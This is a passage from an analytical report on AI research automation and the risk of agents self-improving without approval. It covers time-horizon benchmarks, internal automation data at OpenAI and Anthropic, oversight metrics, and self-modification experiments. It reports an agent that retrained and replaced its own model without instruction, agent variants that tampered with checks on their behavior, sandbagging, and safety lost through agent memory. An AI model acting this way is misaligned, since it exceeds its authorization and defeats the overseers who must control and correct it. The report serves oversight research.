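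A time horizon of one work week is a rough estimate. Before the update, METR's suite had only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and METR (2026) wrote that the choice of tasks alone often made a horizon uncertain by a factor of two in both directions. For a 40-hour horizon, that would mean a range of 20 to 80 hours. The uncertainty can also be much larger, as it was for Claude Opus 4.6, where METR's confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours.

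The human times are uncertain too. When METR enlarged its suite in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours (METR, 2026). In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the horizons with more realistic uncertainty about how long people take. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower a horizon by a factor of 2.3. Counting failed human attempts, which METR leaves out of its averages, raised horizons by 28% to 47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

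This makes the trend more reliable than any single figure, unless METR assigned its best people to its hardest tasks. In that case, which ErnestScribbler could not test for, the doubling time could also be wrong.

The doubling time matters more for planning than the starting horizon. One proposal for replacing OpenAI's Critical threshold would halt development at a two-month horizon. Two months is about 8.7 work weeks, or 3.1 doublings from a one-week horizon. At 3.6 months per doubling, a model would reach the limit about 11 months after GPT-6 Astra, around August 2027. If the starting horizon is wrong by a factor of two, the date moves by only 3.6 months.

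### Disputes over the curve

Any such extrapolation assumes that each doubling is about as hard as the last. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems by allowing the relation between the time a task takes humans and its difficulty for AI to have any smooth shape. The relation was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 30-minute task is hardly more difficult for a model than a 3-minute one. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Above 30 minutes the relation is close to a straight line, so this mainly complicates interpreting the trend's early years.

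Small numbers of tasks can also distort the fitted curve. *How to game the METR plot* cites Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which succeeded on nearly 60% of tasks between one and two hours long, yet had an estimated horizon of only 59 minutes. It had failed every task between two and four hours long, which lowered the whole curve.

Witkin goes further in *Against the METR graph*, arguing that the benchmark reveals almost nothing about whether AI will replace knowledge workers, because its tasks are contrived and its human times come from a small, biased sample of METR's peers. METR concedes much of the point about contrived tasks. Its tasks are self-contained, and the people it hires lack the background knowledge of someone already working on a project, so its human times are probably longer than an experienced employee would need. METR (2026) adds that none of its tasks involves repeated exchanges with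 a person, so even a model with a three-year horizon might not be able to do a three-year job alone.

These objections are strong against using the horizon to forecast job losses, but weaker against using it to compare models, because the tasks and human times are the same for every model.

### Anthropic's speed-up task

Anthropic runs a narrower test on every model it releases. It gives Claude code that trains a small AI model and asks Claude to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speedup of about 3 times. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach a speedup of 4 times.

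The result does not mean that Claude can train a frontier model 52 times faster. Anthropic warns in a footnote against reading it that way, because the multiple depends on how inefficient the starting code is. Code for a frontier training run already reflects years of work by specialists. Even a true 52-fold speedup of training would help less than it seems to. If training took up half of a research cycle and everything else stayed the same, the whole cycle would become only

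$$\frac{1}{0.5 + 0.5/52} \approx 1.96$$

times faster.

Anthropic considers the comparisons between models and with a person more informative. The comparison between models is convincing, since the task stayed the same. The comparison with a person is weaker, because the human figure covers a single working day and RE-Bench showed how much the result can depend on the time allowed. People can also produce very large speedups given more time. METR (2026) reports that in a public contest to train a small language model quickly, 36 contributors set 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026, cutting the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. Claude's 52-fold speedup was on different code, so it does not show that Claude beat the contestants. But they were doing the same kind of work that Claude does in the test, and it took them almost two years.

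In another experiment, Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents more freedom to investigate whether a weak model can reliably supervise the training of a stronger one. The scale was set as in RE-Bench, with 0% for the weak model's own performance and 100% for the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers scored 23% after about a week. The agents scored 97% after 800 combined hours, using about $18,000 of compute. The agents designed all the experiments, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rule, and their method did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells.

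### Two open-ended questions and two rejections

Kirgis and colleagues tested an agent on research questions that, unlike the tasks Anthropic gave its agents, came with no number to improve. They took the central question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and told the agent to answer it and write a paper. Because the papers were unpublished, the agent could not find the answers online or remember them from training. The original researchers then reviewed the agent's papers as they would any conference submission. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation because the agent works on the same question as the researchers without seeing their work.

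One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was about how to detect when a model that works on tables of data receives data unlike what it was built for. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of API credit (prepaid use of the model), separate credit for GPUs, full control of a virtual computer and open access to the web. It could also send drafts to several AI reviewers.

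The authors rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, the personas paper got a 2 and the data paper got a 1. David Africa, who reviewed the personas paper, called its experiments and methods "bizarre, and hard to understand". Viet Nguyen objected that the data paper tested a few signals, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal existed.

The human reviewers found both agents' initial ideas reasonable and similar to their own early approaches. But the agents then tested those ideas on small or artificial datasets and gave up too soon. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on a method after five hours. The other agent discarded six approaches within its first 14 hours, with about 110 hours left, and never tried a fundamentally new one. In the 15 rounds of review that the agents ran themselves, the AI reviewers never accepted a paper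 and identified many of the same flaws as the human reviewers. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Both finished with more than half of their API credit unspent.

The agents did much better at the engineering. Without help, they debugged crashing GPU servers, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote scripts that reproduced their results. Before the test, nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix. The agents got past every technical barrier except one bug in their scaffold.

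This half of the result matters more for unauthorized self-improvement. An agent can fine-tune a copy of itself without an original idea, but it needs to manage GPUs and keep a long job running. In one run, an agent also saved an access token, which works like a password, in its code repository. Inside a company, a careless mistake like this could give other agents unintended access.

The evidence against agents' ability to do autonomous research is limited in some respects. It covers only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them and had their own views on how to answer the questions. The agents had no option to report failure, which may have led them to present weak negative results as findings. Several members of the core team also disclose that they are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. Still, neither rejection was close, and most of the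 same failures appeared when the team repeated the data question with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own scaffold. That agent had a different budget problem, spending its $3,000 in just over two days.

Developers have since released much stronger models, but judgment was still a weakness in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's latest update asked models to design new evaluations for AI, and that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

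### What a test can rule out

Engineering tests can rule out that a model has reached a high threshold, such as the ability to replace a company's researchers, more easily than they can show that it has. An agent with that ability could also speed up a training script or reproduce a paper, so one that tries its best at these tasks and fails has not reached the threshold. Passing is much weaker evidence, because research also includes choosing problems, recognizing dead ends and deciding what would count as an answer.

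Even to rule out a threshold, a developer needs a test that the model can fail. Lee explains that METR needs some tasks that a model can do and some that it can't, so that the model's limit lies between them. If the model solves every task, a time horizon of a month fits the data as well as a time horizon of a year. The test then puts a lower limit on the model's ability, but not the upper limit that the developer needs.

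Replacing saturated tests is slow and expensive, particularly when people have to do each task first. Anthropic has the same problem in hiring. Hume's *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* describes a take-home test in which more than 1,000 applicants for performance-engineering jobs optimized code for a simulated chip. Anthropic has had to redesign the test as Claude has improved, because a version that separates strong applicants from weak ones today may be trivial for the next model.

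A low score can also result from poor elicitation, meaning that the evaluator did not get the model to perform as well as it can. Small choices make a large difference. On MLE-bench, o1-preview's medal rate rose from 16.9% to 34.1% when it had eight attempts at each competition instead of one. In the shadow evaluations, GPT-5.3 Codex could not use the chosen scaffold effectively, and Claude Opus 4.8 wrote much worse papers in trial runs without extended reasoning. The scaffold's bug also forced 19 restarts in the final runs, and the agent lost some of its working memory each time. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that this changed the outcome, since the run with 14 restarts failed in the same ways as the run with five.

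Developers' safeguards can also hinder outside evaluators. Kirgis and colleagues could not test Anthropic's strongest model, Fable 5, because Anthropic had limited its abilities in frontier AI research. The limit may be a sensible safeguard against misuse, but a test of the limited version would underestimate what the unrestricted model can do.

A model that recognizes a test, and would face tighter controls if it did well, has a reason to do badly. METR (2026) warned in February that capable models may moderate their performance on evaluations, and it has improved its automated monitors for detecting deliberate underperformance. OpenAI's adversarial tests of GPT-6 Astra showed that such monitors are not sufficient on their own. Comparing test scores with the model's everyday work is a useful second check. If a model fails to speed up a script in a test but does so every week for the engineers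 who use it, either the test failed to elicit its full ability or the model is holding back.

Cheating causes the opposite error, because an agent that finds a flaw in the scoring program can pass a task without doing it. METR uses software to search its runs for signs of cheating, and several people then review the suspicious ones. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating of this kind in the shadow evaluations, where the agents had less opportunity for it because there was no automatic score to raise.

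A passing score is stronger evidence for OpenAI's High level than for full automation of research. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when METR judged the whole result instead of relying on an automatic score. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that the tasks agents can complete in real research are far shorter than benchmarks suggest, and that the gap is growing.

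## How much research AI does inside OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI published data on its agents' everyday research work twice in the fall of 2026. The first report, *Research acceleration* (2026), compares how long the company's coding agents run with how long its people work. In mid-August, the research organization used 3.1 agent-workdays (eight hours of running time each) for every human workday. Before June, the ratio had been below one.

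The ratio measures agents' activity, not their results. An agent that spends eight hours stuck on a bug counts as much as one that spends eight hours finishing a training script, and four agents working at once reach a full workday in two hours. Activity has kept growing. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad* (2026) reports 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per calendar day in October, 11 times the level in May. For a researcher who works five days a week, that is about 8 agent-workdays per day worked.

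OpenAI sorted the agents' output using Epoch AI's taxonomy of AI research, which has six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analyzing and communicating. Epoch AI considers the standard US database of jobs too broad for tracking the automation of AI research. Agent use grew in every phase between January and August, but high-level planning remained a minimal share of the output.

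### How OpenAI judges success

OpenAI has an AI agent classify whether each task succeeded, and groups the tasks by how long a person would probably need. It leaves out tasks whose outcome is uncertain, which can make the reported success rate much too high or too low. For example, if 30 of 100 tasks succeed, 35 fail and 35 are uncertain, the reported rate would be 30 out of 65, or 46%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 30% to 65%.

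The success rates in the September report include tasks in which a person intervened. Over the preceding six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI's November update, also titled *Research acceleration*, instead reports how often agents finished tasks on their own. Between March and October, that rate rose from an estimated 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

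OpenAI warns that part of this rise may come from changes in what researchers delegate. Its agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code for inference and serving, the systems that run finished models. If a company's agents did only these two kinds of work, and monitoring grew from 10% to 40% of the tasks, the overall success rate would rise from about 30% to 47% without any improvement in the agents. The success rate can also understate improvement, because researchers may hand over harder tasks as they come to trust the agents.

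Agents launched training runs successfully 35% of the time. This low rate offers little protection against an unapproved run, because an agent can try again. If each attempt had an independent 35% chance, the chance of at least one success in five attempts would be

$$1 - 0.65^5 \approx 0.88$$

Real attempts often fail for the same reason, so the actual chance would be lower.

The 46% also looks low next to METR's finding that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a work week half the time. Some of the gap comes from differences in method. METR's human times are probably longer than an OpenAI employee would need, and OpenAI's figure excludes any task in which a person helped. But these differences probably don't explain a gap of more than tenfold. Naam attributes the gap to the messiness of real work, and adds that at an 80% success rate, the length of task OpenAI's agents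 could handle grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend implied.

### What the researchers say

OpenAI also asked its staff how much they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answers to two separate questions were 40% of their team's headcount and 30% of its compute. Clymer and colleagues set one of their deadlines at the point when losing its agents would hurt a company more than losing half its engineers and researchers. By its staff's estimate, OpenAI was close to that point but had not reached it, though the question was hypothetical.

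Infobae reports that in a smaller poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the latest internal model to a mid-career engineer using a 2024 model. This comparison closely matches the High threshold in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

People still supplied most of the ideas. Pretraining researchers credited people with every core idea they identified behind GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, they said they developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One researcher said that one of their ideas began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring credited people with all the ideas they named for both models. These accounts are evidence against full automation of research, but not against the risk of AI agents fine-tuning models without approval.

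### What Anthropic means by "leads"

Anthropic reported on September 17 that Claude led 26% of its model research and development in August. The share was zero in February. Anthropic counts Claude as leading when it can complete most of a task "end-to-end from a high-level prompt" under human supervision, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version of itself*.

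Claude also "collaborated" on about 90% of the work, meaning that it did "large chunks of work under close human direction". The 90% must include some of the work that Claude led, because the two shares add up to more than 100%. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* that Anthropic used a scale developed by Epoch AI and found that Claude was not fully autonomous in any of the work measured.

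"Most of a task" is ambiguous. If Claude writes and tests an experiment in an hour and a person then spends two days deciding whether to believe the result, Claude may have led the task even though the person spent more time on it. The definition also concerns who does the work, not who approves it. Someone who gives Claude a high-level prompt has approved the goal but may not know about every training run Claude starts.

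Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its production systems in May 2026, and that its engineers shipped eight times as much code per quarter as in 2024 (The Next Web, *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*).

### Why progress speeds up less than the work

Eight times as much code does not produce models eight times as fast, because research also includes steps that faster coding doesn't shorten. If AI makes a share $p$ of the work $s$ times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

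$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

If AI makes half the work ten times faster, the overall speedup $S$ is $1/(0.5 + 0.05)$, or about 1.8. Even if AI did its share $p$ of the work instantly, $S$ could not exceed $1/(1-p)$, so a fivefold speedup would require AI to do 80% of the work instantly.

For Anthropic, the formula gives an overall speedup of only 1.35 times if the 26% of work that Claude led took no time. The 90% on which it collaborated could matter more, because making that work 2.25 times faster would double the overall pace. These figures are rough illustrations, since the formula uses shares of research time and Anthropic's percentages may not correspond to time.

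METR's investigation at Anthropic shows the gap between personal productivity and progress. In informal polls and interviews, employees who used the most capable internal model put their productivity at about 12 times what it would be without AI, according to The Indian Express. Yet METR estimated that benchmark scores were growing at only 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In the formula, a twelvefold speedup on 52% of the work would produce the 1.9-fold increase.

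Employees' estimates may also be too high. METR had criticized an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size, coarse questions and framing, and concluded that it gave little evidence about overall risk. The estimate of 12 therefore deserves less weight than the estimate of 1.9.

The contrast between effort and results is even larger at OpenAI. The Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI's frontier models have gained 16.4 points a year on an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index since August 2025. Epoch AI estimates that frontier models have gained 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's rate is about 1.2 times that estimate, although agent activity grew elevenfold in five months. Most of the index data predate that growth, so its full effect may not have appeared yet.

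The formula has limits too, because it assumes that researchers keep doing the same steps in the same proportions. When experiments become easier to run, researchers can run many more of them and rely less on careful selection. The gains also grow quickly near full automation. Raising the automated share from 80% to 90% doubles the maximum speedup from 5 times to 10 times, and at 95% the maximum is 20 times. A company's research could therefore speed up only modestly for years, then sharply once the company automates the last few tasks that are hardest to automate, unless it runs short of compute.

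### OpenAI's pretraining losses

The models themselves provide another kind of evidence about speed. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, before any reinforcement learning (RL), the later stage in which a model tries tasks and training reinforces what scores well. For a text of $N$ tokens, the loss is

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Researchers also call this log-perplexity, and lower is better. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, reports losses on a sample of the company's own code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while the model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics scored about 0.76. In terms of the formula, the typical probability of the correct token rose from about 37% to 47%.

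In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's published results for 13 models, leaving out an unreleased internal model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterward, 7.1 times as fast. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70. At the new pace, the loss would fall from 0.76 to that range in about five to six months, compared with roughly three years at the old pace.

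The factor of seven depends heavily on a slow starting period. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz notes that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were almost three years apart. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and released the accumulated research and compute all at once. On this account, METR compared a stalled period with the recovery that followed. The average over a longer period supports this objection. The loss fell by 0.23 in about four years from GPT-3.5 to the model at 0.76, or almost 0.06 a year, and the recent pace is only about 2.7 times that.

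OpenAI similarly attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and "only in a smaller part to automation", although AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of its newest models. METR, by contrast, attributed most of the acceleration at Anthropic to AI and ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. Both findings can be right because they concern different companies and measures.

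OpenAI switched to a new tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz notes a concern that the chart may not correct for this. If a file has 1,000 tokens and a model's loss is 0.90 per token, the total loss is 900. If a new tokenizer splits the same file into 900 tokens and the model predicts the file equally well, the loss per token rises to 1.0. Such a shift could have hidden real progress during the flat years. Microsoft avoided the problem by testing its MAI-2 base model on OpenAI's data with the same tokenizer, and reported a loss of 0.819.

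Pretraining loss also doesn't reflect improvements from later training. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly equal losses but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of that gain came from RL. Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and raised the same limitation in response to Pachocki's proposal that developers agree on limits based partly on loss. An agent could make a model much more capable through an unapproved round of RL without changing its pretraining loss.

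### Which measures would reveal unapproved work

A company could track all of these figures and still not know whether its agents had started an unapproved run. *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, a March 2026 paper by Chan and colleagues, proposes a broader set of metrics. Some track the extent of automation or the pace of progress, and others track the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. The table sorts the main metrics by whether they could expose unauthorized self-improvement.

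| Metric | What a company would record | Could it reveal unapproved work? |
|---|---|---|
| AI subversion incidents | Cases in which AI systems undermined human control | Yes, if someone detects them |
| AI permission lists | What agents have permission to do | Shows which agents could start a run, but not whether they did |
| Oversight retrospectives | Defects that reviewers missed | Yes, if the review also checks for missing approvals |
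| AI use in high-stakes decisions | Where AI makes or shapes important choices | Shows where human approval may be missing |
| Compute distribution | How the company divides its compute | Only if someone compares it with a list of approved runs |
| Researcher time allocation | How people spend their hours | No, but shows whether they have time to review |
| Evaluations, controlled trials and staff surveys | Ability and productivity | No |
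| Headcount and capital share of spending | The balance between people and machines | No |

Permission lists look like the best place to start. Chan and colleagues consider them among the easiest oversight metrics for a company to collect, and a list can expose a dangerous credential before any agent uses it. Subversion incidents are more direct evidence but take more effort to track, and a count of zero could mean that nothing happened or that nobody noticed. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend combining metrics. For example, they would worry if AI took part in more high-stakes decisions while reviewers found more defects in its work.

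They also suggest that governments collect some of these figures confidentially, perhaps as industry-wide totals. Totals would protect commercial secrets and could show whether incidents were becoming more common, but a regulator that saw only totals couldn't tell which company had lost track of its agents.

Both companies have begun to publish something like a count of incidents. OpenAI disclosed six cases of unexpected or concerning model behavior in September and promised regular reports, as Soni notes. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time in August. It screens every action before an agent carries it out, and that month it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or at least 21,000 actions.

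That number is hard to interpret without knowing how many harmful actions the screening misses. In a separate test, Anthropic's classifier caught 89% of planted commands. If the screening caught the same share of harmful actions, and every block was justified, it would have missed about 2,600. The number of blocked actions also does not distinguish an attempt to start an unapproved training run from a careless command that would have deleted a file.

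## Experiments in which agents changed their own model or code

In September 2026, the AI testing lab Irregular gave a coding agent a repair job, and the agent retrained and replaced the model it ran on. The agent maintained an application that translated ordinary requests into "kelp", a query language Irregular had invented for the test. According to TechRadar's *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction*, the agent and the application ran on the same model, a version of Alibaba's Qwen, whose weights anyone can download.

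Irregular told the agent that users kept reporting wrong answers to kelp queries, asked it to make sure the application handled them, and gave it full access to the command line. The agent could have changed the application's code, but it fine-tuned the model instead and deployed the new version, which also replaced its own model. Irregular calls this "agentic self-modification" and defines it as switching the deployed model without an explicit instruction to train, update weights or deploy a new one.

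The agent had permission to make a repair and enough access to make almost any repair, but nobody had approved or prohibited retraining. This makes the experiment a real counterpart to the hypothetical agent that fine-tunes a copy of itself to fix a slow data pipeline. Fine-tuning was a sensible solution, because Kelp existed only in the test and the model could not have learned it in its original training. A human engineer might well have retrained the model too, but would probably have asked someone before replacing a model that people were using.

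The experiment shows that an agent can modify itself while doing an ordinary job, without any apparent aim of becoming more capable. It doesn't show that an agent would retrain itself when told not to, because this agent had no such instruction. TechRadar doesn't report how often the agent retrained itself, so it may have done so in nearly every run or only rarely. Irregular predicts that agents in real use will find similar workarounds on their own.

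Retraining had side effects that were not apparent from the repair request. Irregular had planted six made-up values in the fine-tuning data, and the new model could reproduce three of them (an API key, an email address and a home address) without access to the original data. File permissions no longer protect a secret once an agent has trained it into a model that other people use. In another test, retraining removed a restriction that Irregular had built into the model, as it can with any safeguard that exists only in the weights.

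Irregular's agent could not have changed itself if it had run on a model separate from the application's, with files its login couldn't overwrite. It could still have replaced the application's model, so a company would also need to require approval before putting any new model into service.

### Agents told to rewrite their own code

In most experiments on self-modification, researchers ask the agent to modify itself. In 2025, the Japanese startup Sakana AI and the University of British Columbia introduced the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own Python code. According to The Decoder's *Sakana AI's Darwin-Gödel Machine evolves by rewriting its own code*, the agent produces variants of itself with different tools or ways of working, and the system tests each one on programming tasks. The system saves the best in an archive and uses them as starting points for more variants.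 It also explores some less promising variants, because a mediocre version can lead to a good one.

The system's success rate on SWE-bench, a test made of real software problems from GitHub, rose from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. A two-week run cost about $22,000. The model's weights stayed fixed, so the whole gain came from changes to the scaffold. A developer that tests a model in only one scaffold may therefore find it well below a capability threshold that it could reach by rewriting that scaffold.

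Some variants tampered with a check on their behavior instead of correcting the behavior the check was meant to catch. The researchers had approved the experiment and authorized the agent to edit its code, but they had not authorized it to defeat their checks. Nothing suggests that the agent was trying to escape oversight. A system that generates many variants and keeps the high-scoring ones will favor tampering whenever tampering raises the score.

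The Darwin Gödel Machine could not edit the procedure it used to improve itself, which people had written. *HyperAgents* (2026), from Meta and several universities, removed that limit by combining the part that does the task and the part that modifies the agent into one program that the agent can edit. According to The Decoder's *Meta's hyperagents improve at tasks and improve at improving*, the original design scored close to zero outside programming unless people adjusted it by hand. The new design's score for predicting whether a conference would accept a paper rose from zero to 0.710, compared with 0.630 for an established baseline, and its score for designing rewards for a simulated four-legged robot rose from 0.060 to 0.372.

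Reviewers of such a system have to examine changes to both the agent and the improvement procedure. Roesner and Kohno's experiment used a system with the same structure, and that system passed on an instruction to skip security checks.

### Writing new weights directly

Developers normally change a model's weights by training it. In November 2026, two groups reported that models could instead improve a model by writing new numbers into its weights. Rikiya Takehi and colleagues at MIT had GPT-6 Astra edit a Qwen model with about 800 million weights. IT之家's *MIT 研究者提出「权重空间编程」*, an article on a Chinese technology site, reports that in 85 of 96 initial answers to math problems, the small model repeated itself until it ran out of space. Astra could analyze the weights in Python and run the model in up to 50 rounds. It traced the repetition to two layers and weakened the signal there by changing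 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the total. The model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 math problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

The edit let the model use ability it already had. When the MIT group tried the method on Gemma 3 270M, a Google model that rarely repeats itself, the score rose only from 6.8% to 7.7%. Astra was also working on models thousands of times smaller than itself, according to Hindustan Times. Oxford researcher Fazl Barez told the newspaper that Astra had probably learned the skill from people's earlier experiments.

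*Exploring Weight-Space Programming* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the math edit in three searches, which gained 29.45, 5.00 and 27.30 percentage points. Astra kept the original weights in six of the paper's 16 searches across seven benchmarks because it could not confirm that any edit was reliably better. The best math edit changed 1,023 weights, while the one that gained 5 points changed more than a million, so a reviewer can't tell from the size of an edit how much it will change a model's behavior.

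*Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He et al., 2026), a preprint led by researchers at the University of Illinois, describes an experiment in which a Qwen model with 27 billion weights edited its own weights. The model had access to its weights, its graded answers to practice math problems, and a Python workspace. It could run itself up to 20 times per session to test its edits. The workspace had no internet access and blocked the calculations used in training.

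In one session, the model noticed that 80.5% of its answers hit the length limit, but that 96% of the answers it finished were correct. It compared its hidden states, the numbers that pass from layer to layer, for 20 answers that finished and 20 that didn't. The difference between the two averages gave it a direction $u$, and it weakened what one layer wrote along that direction:

$$W_{\text{new}} = W - \alpha\, u u^{\top} W$$

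Here $W$ is a weight matrix that produces the layer's output, $u$ has length 1, and $\alpha$ is the fraction of the output along $u$ to remove. The model chose $\alpha = 0.05$, so an output of 10 units along $u$ would become 9.5, and the output in perpendicular directions would stay the same. The edit raised accuracy on 490 new problems from 57.2% to 58.3%.

In later sessions, the researchers added a safeguard. Before the model could submit an edit, their software tested it once on practice problems that the model could not read, and the model then decided whether to submit or withdraw. In eight such sessions, it withdrew five times and submitted three edits. The best edit added 0.5 to one type of parameter in many layers and raised accuracy by 6.6 points, to 63.8%. Again, fewer answers ran out of space. In one answer, the original model had repeated a single sentence 549 times.

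Fan and colleagues emphasize that the accuracy of the model in use only rose over these sessions, but every session started from the original weights, so the model never built on an earlier edit. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) gives the three gains in order as 0.5, 4.0 and 6.6 points, the first of which was not statistically significant. Three different gains in random order would run from smallest to largest one time in six, so this order is poor evidence that the model was getting better at improving itself.

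Smaller models in the same family did badly. The version with 2 billion weights made no edit. The versions with 4 and 9 billion weights added random noise to their own weights, and the 9-billion version submitted an edit that reduced its accuracy from 47.5% to zero. An agent that edits its own weights without approval could break a service people rely on.

Fan and colleagues also had the 27-billion model repair a damaged copy of itself, in which they had overwritten eight rows of one matrix with noise. The model found the damaged matrix and limited its extreme values, which raised the copy's accuracy from zero to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% for the undamaged model. The damage was easy to spot because the largest value was 1,397 times the typical one. The workspace didn't block access to files, so the model could have looked for the original weights on disk, but none of its code opened them.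 One session is too little to show that it would behave the same way if the repair were harder.

The Illinois model had explicit permission to edit itself, so the experiment does not show whether a model would do so without permission. It does affect which safeguards matter, because each of the sessions with the largest gains took only a few hours on one GPU and started no training job. Checking training jobs against a register of approved runs would miss such edits, and a meter would show only a model answering math problems. The company would have to control who can write to the weights. It could also compare digital fingerprints of the model in service and the approved version, which would reveal a change to even one weight.

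### What reviewers could learn from edited weights

A fingerprint shows that someone changed a model, but not what the change does. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute in London (2026) tested whether AI could help determine a change's effect. They gave GPT-6 Astra two small language models as plain numbers. One had learned to produce gibberish whenever a secret keyword appeared. Astra identified that model in all 10 runs when the examples that taught this behavior were present throughout training, but in 7 of 10 when they came in extra training at the end. Random guessing would get at least 7 of 10 right about 17% of the time. Astra never found the keyword or described the behavior.

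The second result is more relevant to self-modification, because an agent that fine-tunes itself makes small changes to a finished model. Astra could not run code in this test, so an auditor with more tools might do better. For now, a company would learn more by retesting the modified model's behavior than by having an AI read its weights.

Goworek and colleagues doubt that weight editing will lead to recursive self-improvement. They suspect that running a frontier model as an editor could cost more than training a small model from scratch, and they cite an analysis in which the MIT gain shrank sharply under different settings for generating answers. The Illinois experiment partly addresses the cost concern, since a mid-sized model did the editing itself on one GPU. Their second point is stronger, because both groups got their main gains by stopping models from rambling, and a model that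 already finishes its answers has less to gain. Hu and colleagues found the same pattern with a 9-billion-weight model that already scored 97.7% on MATH-500. The edit they evaluated lowered its score slightly.

Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi (2026), in *WeightBench*, tested several models on 42 tasks and concluded that frontier agents can write small control networks but cannot yet patch language models. Astra did edit Qwen successfully, but it could test its edits on the model repeatedly. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, a 2026 critique, warns that an edit that raises a score may come from search rather than understanding. This distinction matters more to scientists studying how networks work than to a security team, because an agent with write access and enough attempts could improve itself without understanding why the edit worked.

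### Safety lost during approved updates

Self-updating can also make an agent less safe when the updating is authorized and nobody attacks the agent. The 2025 paper *Your Agent May Misevolve* calls this "misevolution" and examines it in agents that update their model, memory, tools or workflow. In one test, a coding agent refused 99.4% of harmful requests at first, but only 54.4% after it began drawing on its own memory, according to MEXC News' *Self-Evolving AI Agents Can ‘Unlearn’ Safety, Study Warns*. The share of attacks that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. If both rates cover the same requests, the agent using memory neither refused nor carried out the remaining 25%.

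In that test, the agent's memory was enough to cause the drop in refusals, so a company can lock a model's weights and still end up with a less safe agent. Safety tests run before release would not reveal the change. The researchers had some success teaching the agent to treat its memories as references rather than orders, but this did not restore the original refusal rate. They also reduced vulnerabilities by checking new tools before the agent added them.

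The study shows that someone can approve an update process without knowing what it will produce, which is a good reason to repeat safety tests after updates. It provides no evidence that agents defy their instructions. The agents ran on models from 2025, so the numbers may not apply to current ones.

### How the Infinity Machine limits its own changes

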